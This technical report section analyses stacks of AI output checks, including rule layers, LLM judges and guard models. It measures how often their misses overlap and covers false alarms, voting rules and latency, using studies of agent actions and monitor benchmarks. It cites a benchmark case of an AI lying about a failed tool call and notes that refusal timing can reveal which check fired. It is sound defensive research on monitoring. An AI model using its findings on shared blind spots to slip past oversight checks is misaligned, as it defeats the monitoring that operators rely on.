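Yang's agent actions provide the closest measurement of a stack of output checks, because the rule layer and four judges all evaluated the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which were bad. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, so the results apply only to these collections and don't show what a determined attacker could achieve.

Yang withheld the human-written description of each action from the judges so that they would not see the answers. Of the 560 descriptions of bad actions, 126 contained a word that revealed the threat. In a separate test on the cloud services collection, showing the descriptions to a DeepSeek judge reduced its misses from five to none.

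Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 bad actions (10.5%). They shared 29 of those misses (the 5.2% mentioned earlier; φ = 0.43), compared with about 6 expected if their misses were independent. Each judge caught only about half of what the other missed. The rule layer missed 75 bad actions (13.4%) and shared 7 of those misses with one of these judges, close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent.

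The other pairs showed the same split. If a verdict of "review" counts as a miss, the six pairs of judges had correlations between 0.33 and 0.60, all statistically significant. The four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge had correlations between −0.03 and 0.05, and none was significant.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Three of the four judges came from one vendor, so Yang also ran the DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections. Its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the single-vendor judges' misses overlapped with one another.

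Yang estimated how much of the overlap between judges came from difficult actions, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, by scoring each action by how many of the remaining checks missed it. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks supplied the difficulty score and how "review" counted, so the study does not settle the question. The rest could come from habits the judges share or from difficulty the score did not capture.

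### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Multiplication-equivalent layers are Yang's name for the count of equivalent independent checks described earlier. With g as the geometric mean of the stack's miss rates, the count is

n_mult = ln P / ln g

If the product formula holds, n_mult equals the number of checks in the stack. Because P cannot exceed the smallest miss rate, n_mult also has a floor:

floor = ln(smallest m) / ln g

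The minimum n_mult is 1 if all the miss rates are equal and higher if they differ. For the four-check example, the minimum is 1.58. With the 1% blind spot, P = 0.0103 and n_mult is 2.4, so the four checks are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones.

The table gives Yang's results for five stacks, with "review" counted as a miss. The predicted numbers come from multiplying the individual miss rates.

| Stack | Joint misses predicted, of 560 | Joint misses measured | n_mult | Floor |
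|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus judges | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| All four judges | 0.16 | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku judge | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus judge | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 0.02 | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The product formula does worse for larger stacks. It predicts that the four judges together miss about 0.03% of bad actions, but they missed 3.4%. Adding the rules lowered the miss rate to 0.36%, still about 90 times the prediction for five checks. That ratio is uncertain because it is based on only two joint misses, and Yang's 95% interval for the number of equivalent layers runs from 2.14 to 3.81.

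The number of equivalent layers, n_mult, describes how much the checks' misses overlap, so it cannot replace P. Two excellent checks that share their few misses score close to 1, but may still let fewer bad outputs through than two poor checks with independent misses, which score 2. An operator can use n_mult to choose which checks to combine, but needs the joint miss rate to know how many bad outputs escape.

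A check's individual miss rate is also a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. For each of the four possible stacks of three judges, Yang counted how many of the stack's misses an extra check would catch. In total, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22, although their individual miss rates were similar. If "review" counts as a catch, the totals are much closer, at 31 and 21, and in an older set of verdicts the gap disappeared.

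Improving one check may therefore not improve the stack. Yang added a pack of cloud-related rules that lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the improved layer caught no more of any three-judge stack's misses than before. Almost all the improvement came on the cloud collection, where all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program version more reliable but can leave the versions less diverse. An operator who corrects every check against the same list of known failures may lower the miss rates but increase the overlap among the remaining misses.

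### What Yang could not establish

Near-zero correlations between rules and judges suggest independence, but Yang did not establish it. The odds ratio compares the odds that a judge misses a bad action when the rules missed it with the odds when they caught it, and it equals 1 under independence. Yang's test required each pair's odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2, and no pair of rules and judge passed. The sample of 560 bad actions was too small for three of the four pairs to pass even if their odds ratio was exactly 1, and one pair's 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

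A looser test required only that φ lie between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang rejected the test because it could not detect even that much dependence.

Independence also helps little if a check misses too much. The rule layer missed 52.9% of bad actions on the cloud collection, which its rules did not target. Its pairs with the judges scored 1.75 to 2.05 equivalent layers there, which looks close to independence, but their floors were already between 1.54 and 1.73. Even when misses are fully independent, a layer that misses half the bad actions lets through half of what its partner misses.

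The split between rules and judges was weaker on data from another team. Yang ran the rules and three judges on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky code snippets, and compared the results on 558 of them. The rules missed 431, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, still closer to independence than pairs of judges, which scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The product formula would have understated the joint misses of both kinds of pair.

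### Evidence from models that answer questions

Larger studies of overlapping errors mostly measure wrong answers rather than missed bad outputs. None measures exactly how often checks miss the same bad output, so their results do not give an escape probability for a stack.

Chen's all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong, is the closest in form to P, the share of bad outputs that every check misses. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems and got answers from every model on 330 of them. The best model was wrong on 16.4% of these 330. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

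Chen then calculated that if one hidden normal factor produced the pairwise correlations, they would imply a figure of 2.1%, or 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair of models. The calculation matched the data for pools of two models, but the gap widened as the pools grew, which Chen attributes to a common blind spot. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, however, because every model that solved such a problem correctly would be marked wrong, and 17 problems are few enough for some bad entries to matter.

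The calculation uses the hidden factor's correlation, which is larger than φ and has to be estimated separately. Here it is 0.78, while φ averaged 0.53 for Chen's models. Mistakenly using φ instead predicts an all-wrong rate of 0.16% and makes the excess look like a factor of 32.

Chen's results also depended on the form of the questions. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, there were essentially none that all the models got wrong when they chose from a list of answers, but all of them failed on the same 10 when they had to write the answer themselves. An output check also has a short list of choices, to pass an output or raise an alarm, so a weak check will sometimes be right by luck. It is unclear which question format is the better guide to how often checks miss the same outputs.

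Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied nine judges from seven model families. They labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average φ between judges was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes:

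effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as reliable as the average of all nine. It suits a panel that decides by majority, but it does not give the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while multiplying their error rates predicts 0.04 items. Yang's formula converts those figures to 2.64 multiplication-equivalent layers. Kohli's judges also err in both directions, so for an output check their errors would correspond to a mixture of misses and false alarms.

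Kohli found that shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy, far less than Yang's estimates for misses. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and Yang by what other checks missed. An item that is easy for people but hard for most language models would count as difficult only by Yang's measure.

More accurate judges do not necessarily share fewer errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three vendors, were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The two-check formula gives a similar ratio, 7.4, for two judges with 8% error rates and the same correlation.

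In the same study, the errors of these and other leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models. Adding five smaller judges to six leading ones raised the effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But under the any-alarm rule, weaker judges may also add many false alarms, which the effective-vote count does not measure separately. Like Kohli's, the study measures wrong judgements, not missed bad outputs.

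*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered the most models but gave the least direct measure of how often two checks miss the same output. It compared 71 models' answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, and accurate models agreed more often than inaccurate ones.

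The 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong, and it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Two checks that agree on every shared error could have a joint miss rate of 5% or of 0.01%. The finding still suggests that choosing judges from different vendors is a weak guarantee of independence, which is consistent with what Yang and Hossain and colleagues found using more direct measures.

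### Checking a claimed escape probability

The most reliable way to find P is to run bad outputs through the complete stack and count the escapes. Combining results from separate tests of the layers can mislead even if no rates are multiplied. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured a failure rate of 0.573 for a six-layer stack, but counting the failures that all six layers shared when tested separately had given 0.473.

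If N independent bad outputs go through the stack and none escapes, P could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of P at which a run of N catches would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − P)ᴺ = 0.05, so P ≈ 3/N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. An operator needs about 3,000 bad outputs with no escapes to support a claim that P is at most 0.001, and about 6,000 to support the 0.0005 that the product formula gives in the four-check example. One escape doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so the operator then needs about 4,700 bad outputs to support 0.001.

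Small tests with no joint misses therefore prove less than they seem to. In one of Yang's collections, the rules and any single judge shared no misses on 129 bad actions. The upper bound is 2.3%, well above the 1.4% that independence predicted for one such pair over all the data. Chen found no question that all the models got wrong among 130 multiple-choice science questions and gives an upper bound of 3%. (Chen's figure is the top of a two-sided interval, for which the numerator is 3.7 instead of 3.)

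Exposing a large blind spot takes far fewer outputs than ruling out a small one. If the true escape probability P is 0.01, a test with 300 bad outputs has a 95% chance of at least one escape. If P is 0.001, the same test will find no escapes 74% of the time.

Running the checks in series saves computation during the test. If the checks in the example miss independently, then of 6,000 bad outputs, about 3,000 get past A, 600 get past B and 60 get past C, so the slow check D has to process only those 60. The operator still has to collect and label all 6,000. Testing D directly on outputs that A, B and C are known to have missed would avoid that work, but those outputs must represent the misses in real traffic, not just near-copies of a few incidents.

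The 3/N bound has the same weakness. It applies only to the kinds of outputs in the test, so a test on 3,000 English examples gives no bound for outputs in another language. If many of the examples are variations on one another, the effective N is smaller than the number of examples.

Testing a stack directly becomes impractical when the target escape probability is very small. Confirming P = 0.000001, for example, would take about three million bad outputs with no escapes. Multiplying the individual checks' escape probabilities is tempting because it avoids such tests, but it assumes that the checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify it at the failure rates such software requires, and that the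 arguments for assuming it without experiments are too weak.

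## False alarms grow with the stack

A good output gets through a stack only if every check passes it, which check i does with probability 1 − fᵢ. If the checks raise false alarms independently, the stack's false alarm rate is

F = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

In the four-check example, F = 1 − 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.99 = 2.09%. With five checks at f = 2% each, the stack blocks 9.6% of good outputs.

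Without independence, F still lies within a range:

the largest of f₁, …, fₙ ≤ F ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

The sum is an upper bound because it counts each blocked good output once for every check that blocks it. The lower bound holds because the stack blocks everything that any single check blocks. In the four-check example, F ranges from 1% to 2.1%, so overlap can change it by a factor of about two, while it could move P anywhere between 0 and 0.05. Overlap also helps the operator here, because checks that block the same good outputs block fewer of them in total.

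The range assumes that each check behaves the same in the stack as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards that partly rewrite prompts and instructions. Their assembled stack refused 83% of benign prompts, compared with 60% when they combined the refusals from separate tests.

### A ceiling on the number of checks

An operator who accepts a false alarm rate of at most F_max can use only so many checks. For equal, independent checks,

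n ≤ ln(1 − F_max) / ln(1 − f), rounded down

For small rates, the number of checks allowed is close to F_max / f. A false-alarm budget of 1% allows two checks at f = 0.5%, five at 0.2% or ten at 0.1%.

The target escape rate sets a minimum number of checks, and the false-alarm budget sets a maximum, which can be lower than the minimum. At m = 0.1, a target of 0.0001 requires four checks. With f = 0.5% per check, four checks give F = 1.99%, about twice the budget. Two checks stay within the budget but let through 1% of bad outputs, a hundred times the target. No number of these checks meets both limits, so the operator would need either four checks with f of at most 0.25% or two with m of at most 0.01.

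Some published guard models exceed a 1% budget on their own. *Safety-Flag* measured four of them on the same benchmark items, as *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports in these averages:

| Guard model | False alarm rate (f) | Miss rate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

If these four checks erred independently, a stack of them would miss only 0.3% of bad items but block 35% of good ones. Without assuming independence, the stack would block between 18.7% and 40.4% of good items, depending on how much the checks' false alarms overlap.

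Rates on ordinary traffic can be much lower. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* the classifiers that Anthropic trained to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for the previous generation. Twenty independent checks with f = 0.05% would fit within a 1% budget. But these systems detect a narrow range of content, so a check that enforces a broad policy may not achieve such a low rate.

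An operator also has to remeasure f when conditions change. Yang has two sets of verdicts from judges recorded as the same versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but collected with different instructions and batch sizes. On the 379 good actions, the three judges raised 9, 6 and 4 false alarms in the older set and 13, 76 and 18 in the newer one. For a stack of all three, F is therefore between 2.4% and 5.0% with the older verdicts and between 20.1% and 28.2% with the newer ones. Sonnet's misses were lower in the newer set, so an operator who measured only misses would have seen an improvement.

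Repeated calls to one judge also use up the false-alarm budget. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested the rule "reject a solution if any of 16 sampled judgements rejects it" under a cap on how many correct solutions a rule may reject. The evaluation replaced any rule that broke the cap with one that passes everything, so in most settings the any-rejection rule caught nothing. In one group of settings where it stayed within the cap, it caught 83% of wrong solutions, compared with 66% for a single judgement.

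Even without a fixed budget, an extra check can cost more than it gains. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, formed every possible committee of one to six language models from a pool of six and had them review database queries written by other models or by committee members. A committee accepted a query only if every member approved it, which is the any-alarm rule. They scored committees by Youden's J, the share of correct queries accepted minus the share of incorrect ones accepted. In the notation used here,

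J = (1 − F) − P

For independent checks with m = 0.1 and f = 2%, J is 0.880 with one check, 0.950 with two and 0.940 with three. The third check catches another 0.9% of bad outputs but blocks another 1.9% of good ones. J gives P and F equal weight, so it doesn't account for how common bad outputs are or how much harm each one does. Ullah and Serwadda concluded that small committees of strong judges can accept fewer wrong queries while still passing many correct ones, and that the choice of members matters.

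### Comparing stacks at the same false alarm rate

The product formula makes stacking look better than it is, because a larger stack also raises more false alarms. A single check could also catch more bad outputs if the operator let it raise more alarms. For a fair comparison, we hold the false-alarm rate F constant and see how the escape probability P changes.

Suppose each check gives an output a score. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for good outputs and 2.5 for bad ones. Within each kind of output, the checks' scores are independent. The table compares three ways to use these checks. The "Fixed thresholds" column keeps each check at f = 1% and lets F grow, while the last two columns hold F at 1%.

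| Checks | P with fixed thresholds | F with fixed thresholds | P under the any-alarm rule, F = 1% | P with one threshold on the summed score, F = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1.0% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 19% | 2.0% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 3.0% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 4.9% | 11% | 0.05% |

With two checks and F held at 1%, each check can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.5%. The operator has to raise both thresholds from 2.33 to 2.57, which increases each check's miss rate from 43% to 53%. The escape probability is then 0.53² = 28%, compared with 19% at the original thresholds. A single check with F = 2.0% would miss 33%, so about 10 of the 24 percentage points that the second check seems to gain come from accepting more false alarms.

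In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2025) built a monitor for messages between trip-planning AI agents and tested it on 500 synthetic attacks and 500 harmless messages. The monitor combined a set of four regular expressions, a check for suspicious sequences of messages, and a language model that scored five kinds of risk. The table compares the results for the language model alone with the results when any of the three components could raise an alarm.

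| Language model | Setup | Attacks caught, of 500 | False alarms, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | model alone | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 12B | all three components | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | model alone | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | all three components | 276 | 58 |

The other components added 27 false alarms to Gemma's 57 and caught nothing new. The regular expressions alone blocked 50 harmless messages, 23 of which Gemma had also blocked. If the false alarms had been independent, F would have been 20.3% instead of the measured 16.8%. Even with this overlap, the regular expressions made the stack worse, because Gemma already caught everything they did.

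For Qwen, the extra components caught 59 more attacks but added 47 false alarms. Gosmar and Dahl also tried lowering Qwen's threshold, choosing the new value on half of the messages and testing it on the other half. The share of attacks caught rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, while F rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. The full stack at the original threshold caught 55.2% of attacks over the whole set, with an F of 11.6%. Before adding a check, an operator should find out how many attacks the existing one can catch at the same false alarm rate.

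These results depend partly on the test's design. Gosmar and Dahl deliberately put phrases that the regular expressions look for into harmless messages, and the attacks rated medium or hard mostly avoided them. Regular expressions might do better on natural traffic. The test also suggests that an operator can keep the useful rules and drop the rest. When only two of the four expressions could raise an alarm on their own, Gemma's stack returned to 419 catches and 57 false alarms.

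### Why adding the scores works better

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, identifies the best rule for a given false alarm rate F. For each output, we calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable its scores are for a bad output as for a good one. We block the output if the ratio exceeds a threshold. No other rule that uses the same scores and has the same F misses fewer bad outputs.

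The reason is that blocking a combination of scores adds false alarms in proportion to how often good outputs produce it, and catches bad outputs in proportion to how often bad outputs produce it. To catch the most bad outputs within a fixed limit on false alarms, we should first block the combinations with the highest ratio of bad to good outputs and continue until we reach the limit.

For the two normally distributed scores s₁ and s₂ in the example, the likelihood ratio is

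exp(2.5 × (s₁ + s₂) − 6.25)

The likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of the two scores, so a threshold on the sum is the best possible rule. The any-alarm rule passes an output that scores 2.3 on both checks, because both scores are below 2.57, although bad outputs are about 190 times as likely as good ones to have these scores. It blocks an output that scores 2.6 on one check and 0 on the other, although bad outputs are only 1.3 times as likely as good ones to have those scores. The sum rule, with its threshold at 3.29, blocks the first output and passes the second.

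The plain sum is best only when the checks are equally good and their scores have the same scale. For other independent checks, the operator has to convert each score into the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and add the results. If the scores are correlated, the operator needs their joint distribution instead.

Bare verdicts contain much less information. In the four-check example, an alarm from D alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, but passes from A, B and C bring the combined ratio down to about 0.96. Good outputs are then slightly more likely than bad ones to produce this pattern. The any-alarm rule blocks all such outputs regardless of the three passes. Bare verdicts also don't show whether the output passed A, B and C easily or narrowly.

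*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) set each method's threshold to allow 1% false alarms on safe conversations similar to the training data. It then tested the methods on seven kinds of bad behaviour absent from the training data, such as lying about a failed tool call. One guard model caught 38.8% on average. Five guard models under the any-alarm rule, with a shared threshold applied to their highest score, caught 37.1%. The five models' scores were highly correlated, so the extra four did not improve detection.

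Combining different kinds of score worked better. To gauge how unusual a conversation is, Feng and colleagues measured how improbable its text is under a language model and how far the guard model's internal activations lie from those for safe training conversations. A weighted sum of these two measures and the guard's score caught 45.7%. The weighting was necessary because the activation distances ranged from about 50 to 100, while the guard's scores were much smaller. The researchers chose the weight without using any of the seven new kinds of bad behaviour, so the gain did not come from tuning on the test data.

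The 1% false alarm rate did not hold for different traffic. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard combined with the activation measure flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data that defined "normal" reduced this to 7.6%. An operator therefore needs to measure F separately for each language and kind of use, because a stack can have a low average F while blocking almost all good outputs in one language.

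### Voting

A voting rule blocks an output only when a minimum number of checks object. It needs no scores. If two of three equal, independent checks must object, a bad output escapes when at least two miss it, and a good output is blocked when at least two raise false alarms:

P = 3m²(1 − m) + m³

F = 3f²(1 − f) + f³

For checks with m = 0.1 and f = 2%, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Escape probability (P) | False alarm rate (F) |
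|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.1 | 2% |
| Any of three must object | 0.001 | 5.9% |
| Two of three must object | 0.028 | 0.12% |
| All three must object | 0.271 | 0.0008% |

Blocking an output when at least two of three checks flag it gives both a lower escape probability and fewer false alarms than using one check. Blocking it when any of the three flags it gives a much lower escape probability than the two-of-three rule, but blocks about 50 times as many good outputs.

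Voting looks even better if the operator can adjust the thresholds. With three of the normally distributed scores from the earlier example and F held at 1%, two-of-three voting misses 8.1% of bad outputs, compared with 20% for the any-alarm rule and 2.3% for the summed score. Under voting, a single false alarm doesn't block an output, so each check can have an f of 5.9%, which lowers its m to 17%.

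That comparison assumes every check has a reasonable chance of catching every bad output. When checks specialise, the one that detects a problem can be outvoted. If only one of three checks works in a given language, two-of-three voting lets through nearly every bad output in that language, while the any-alarm rule blocks those that the one check detects. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, a majority vote among the three components cut false alarms from 84 to 23 with Gemma, but also cut attacks caught from 419 to 158. The regular expressions missed all the medium and hard attacks, and Gemma could not block a message by itself.

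Voting also relies on independence to keep false alarms low. If three checks all flag the same 2% of good outputs, F is 2% whether the rule requires one, two or three flags. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies the same calculation to a related error, where a judge changes its verdict on a clear case after an edit that should make no difference. For three independent judges with error rates u₁, u₂ and u₃, the majority errs with probability at most u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃.

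The evidence for independence there is that, for every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on less than 20% of the cases where at least one did. How strongly this supports independence depends on the judges' error rates. If two judges each err on 30% of cases, a 20% overlap is close to what independence predicts. If each errs on 10%, the same overlap means they err together more than three times as often as independent judges would.

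### How many blocked outputs were really bad

F is the share of good outputs that the stack blocks, but a person who reviews blocked outputs sees a different figure, the share of them that were bad. Bayes' rule gives it:

share of blocked outputs that were bad = π(1 − P) / [π(1 − P) + (1 − π)F]

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are bad and blocked. The denominator adds the good outputs that the stack blocks. For a million outputs, the four-check example gives:

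| Share of bad outputs (π) | Bad outputs blocked | Good outputs blocked | Share of blocked outputs that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,950 | 18,769 | 84% |
| 1% | 9,995 | 20,646 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20,834 | 4.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 20,853 | 0.5% |

The checks are equally accurate in every row. The last column falls because there are fewer bad outputs to catch, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. When P is small and π is close to F, about half of the blocked outputs are bad.

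Tests with equal numbers of good and bad examples can therefore be misleading about how a stack will perform in use. In Gosmar and Dahl's balanced test, 83% of the messages that the full stack with Qwen flagged were attacks. If attacks made up 1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, 4.6% of the flagged messages would be attacks. The extra components would then raise about 79 false alarms for each additional attack they caught.

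The same calculation helps decide whether to add a check. With π = 1%, adding D to A, B and C blocks about 103 more good outputs for every additional bad one it stops. Even ignoring the added delay and computation, D is then worthwhile only if an escape does more than about 103 times as much harm as a false alarm. With π = 0.01%, the ratio is more than 10,000. For the checks in the voting table and π = 1%, 89% of the outputs that two-of-three voting blocks are bad, compared with 15% under the any-alarm rule.

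Operators can measure F more easily than P because good outputs are plentiful. When bad outputs are rare, the share of all traffic that a stack blocks is close to F, and usually slightly above it. By the 3/N rule, 30,000 good outputs with no false alarms would support a claim that F is at most 0.01%. When π is 0.01%, the stack would need an F of about that size for half of the outputs it blocks to be bad.

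## Added latency when checks run one after another

False alarms affect only the good outputs that a stack blocks, but delay affects every output that it releases. When checks run in series, an output that passes all of them waits for the sum of their running times:

added latency = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

In the four-check example, running the checks one after another adds 1,005 ms, and D accounts for 80% of that. Dropping both A and B would save only 55 ms and let through ten times as many bad outputs. Dropping D would save 800 ms but let through 20 times as many. If the checks ran in parallel, the added latency would be only that of the slowest check.

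Each check adds any fixed delay involved in calling it. If each of the four checks ran on its own server and each call spent 10 ms on the network, the total wait would grow by 40 ms.

### Means add, but percentiles do not

A check's running time varies from call to call, for example because some outputs are longer or other requests are using the same processor. The mean total time is the sum of the checks' mean times, whether or not those times are independent.

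We can test a latency figure by comparing the sum of the component times with the measured total. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) timed a small classifier that checks prompts. Turning the prompt into a list of numbers takes 35.3 ms, and classifying the list takes 2.7 ms in the version that uses logistic regression. These add up to 38.0 ms, but the measured mean for the whole process was 53.2 ms. The component timings must have left something out, and Ahmed and colleagues point to data conversion, scheduling on the graphics processor (GPU) and memory clean-up. The median was only 40.9 ms, so a few very slow calls probably explain most of the gap. The abstract gives 37.6 ms as the "end-to-end" latency, but that is the sum of the components for another version, whose measured mean was 54.9 ms.

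The variance of the total time is the sum of the checks' variances only if their times are uncorrelated. Otherwise it also includes twice the covariance of each pair of checks. If five checks each have a standard deviation of 100 ms, the total has a standard deviation of 224 ms when their times are independent, and 500 ms when all five speed up and slow down together, as they might on one overloaded GPU.

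Latency targets usually concern the slow cases, such as the 99th percentile, which is the time that 99% of calls stay within. Suppose each check's time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 ms, so that most calls are short and a few are long. The chance that one check takes longer than t milliseconds is e^(−t/100). It falls to 1% at 100 × ln 100 = 461 ms. For five independent checks in series, the chance that the total exceeds t is

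e⁻ˣ × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24), where x = t/100

This falls to 1% at x = 11.6, or 1,160 ms.

| | Mean | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 100 ms | 69 ms | 461 ms |
| Five times the figure for one check | 500 ms | 347 ms | 2,303 ms |
| Five checks in series | 500 ms | 467 ms | 1,160 ms |

Adding the five checks' 99th percentiles gives 2,303 ms, about twice the true 99th percentile of the total, because the checks are rarely all slow on the same output. The total exceeds 2,303 ms only about 1.4 times in a million. Adding the medians underestimates the median total, because it ignores the occasional long calls that raise the total.

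Adding the 99th percentiles can also give too low a figure. Suppose each of five checks takes 50 ms, except for 0.9% of calls, which take a full second. Each check's 99th percentile is 50 ms, and the five add up to 250 ms. But 4.4% of outputs have at least one slow call, so the 99th percentile of the total is 1,200 ms. Adding the five 99.8th percentiles instead gives an upper bound that always holds. Each check exceeds its 99.8th percentile 0.2% of the time, so the total exceeds the sum at most 1% of the time, however the times are related. For the exponential checks this bound is 3,107 ms, which is too loose for most planning, so it is better to time the whole stack.

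It is not always clear which of these a published figure represents. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes a pipeline with four stages in series: pattern rules, a classifier, a language model that must answer in a fixed format, and a group of judges. The paper writes the total latency as the sum of the four stage times and requires its 95th percentile to stay within 150 ms. It reports 118 ms both as the "combined" 95th percentile of the stages and as an end-to-end latency. If this figure is the sum of the stages' 95th percentiles, the real 95th percentile of the total could be quite different.

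When one check is much slower than the rest, it causes most of the variation in total latency. If the times in the four-check example were independent and exponentially distributed, with their means unchanged, D would contribute 96% of the variance. The 99th percentile would be 3,684 ms for D alone and 3,907 ms for the whole stack, so making A, B and C instantaneous would barely shorten the slowest cases.

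### Stopping at the first alarm

A series stack can stop as soon as one check raises an alarm. If the checks have the same miss rate m and miss independently, a bad output reaches check k only if the k − 1 checks before it all missed, which has probability mᵏ⁻¹. The average number of checks that a bad output meets is therefore

1 + m + m² + … + mⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − mⁿ) / (1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and four checks, a bad output goes through 1.11 checks on average. This average cannot exceed 1 / (1 − m), so it would still be 1.11 with a hundred such checks. A good output moves on to the next check with probability 1 − f, and replacing m with 1 − f in the formula gives an average of (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ) / f checks. With f = 0.5% and four checks, that is 3.97.

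For unequal checks, we multiply each running time by the chance that the output gets that far. In the order A, B, C, D, the average for a bad output in the example is

5 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 800 = 53 ms

Half of the bad outputs stop after 5 ms, 40% after 55 ms and 9% after 205 ms. The remaining 1% reach check D. The same calculation for good outputs gives 995 ms.

Early stopping doesn't shorten the wait for released outputs, because each one has passed all four checks and waited 1,005 ms. It lowers the average for good outputs by 10 ms only because the stack wrongly blocks 2.1% of them, after 539 ms on average. Early stopping does speed up refusals and save machine time. The time to the first alarm also affects users if the system responds to an alarm by writing a new output, because they then wait for the alarm, the new text and a full pass through the checks.

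A test set with many bad outputs can therefore make a stack look much faster than it is. If half of the test set is bad, the example stack averages 524 ms, about half the latency users will experience. Overlapping misses have little effect on this average. With the 1% blind spot described earlier, the mean for bad outputs rises from 53 to 60 ms.

Early stopping can also reveal which check raised the alarm, because someone could measure whether a refusal took 5, 55, 205 or 1,005 ms. Holding every refusal until 1,005 ms would prevent this.

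### The best order

With early stopping, the order of the checks changes how long blocked outputs take. To find the best order, consider two neighbouring checks, X and Y, with running times t_X and t_Y and independent probabilities b_X and b_Y of blocking an output. Swapping them doesn't affect the checks before them. It doesn't affect the checks after them either, because the same outputs get past both. For each output that reaches the pair, the average time is

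X first: t_X + (1 − b_X) × t_Y

Y first: t_Y + (1 − b_Y) × t_X

Both expressions contain t_X + t_Y. After removing it, X first is faster if b_X × t_Y is greater than b_Y × t_X, or equivalently if

t_X / b_X < t_Y / b_Y

The stack is fastest when the checks run in increasing order of the ratio of time to blocking probability. If two neighbouring checks are out of order, swapping them makes the stack faster, and repeating these swaps sorts the whole stack.

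Operations researchers study this as the sequential testing problem. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the field, gives the same rule for series functions, which equal 1 only if all their inputs equal 1. Release under the any-alarm rule is a series function. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) cites Garey's 1973 work for this case.

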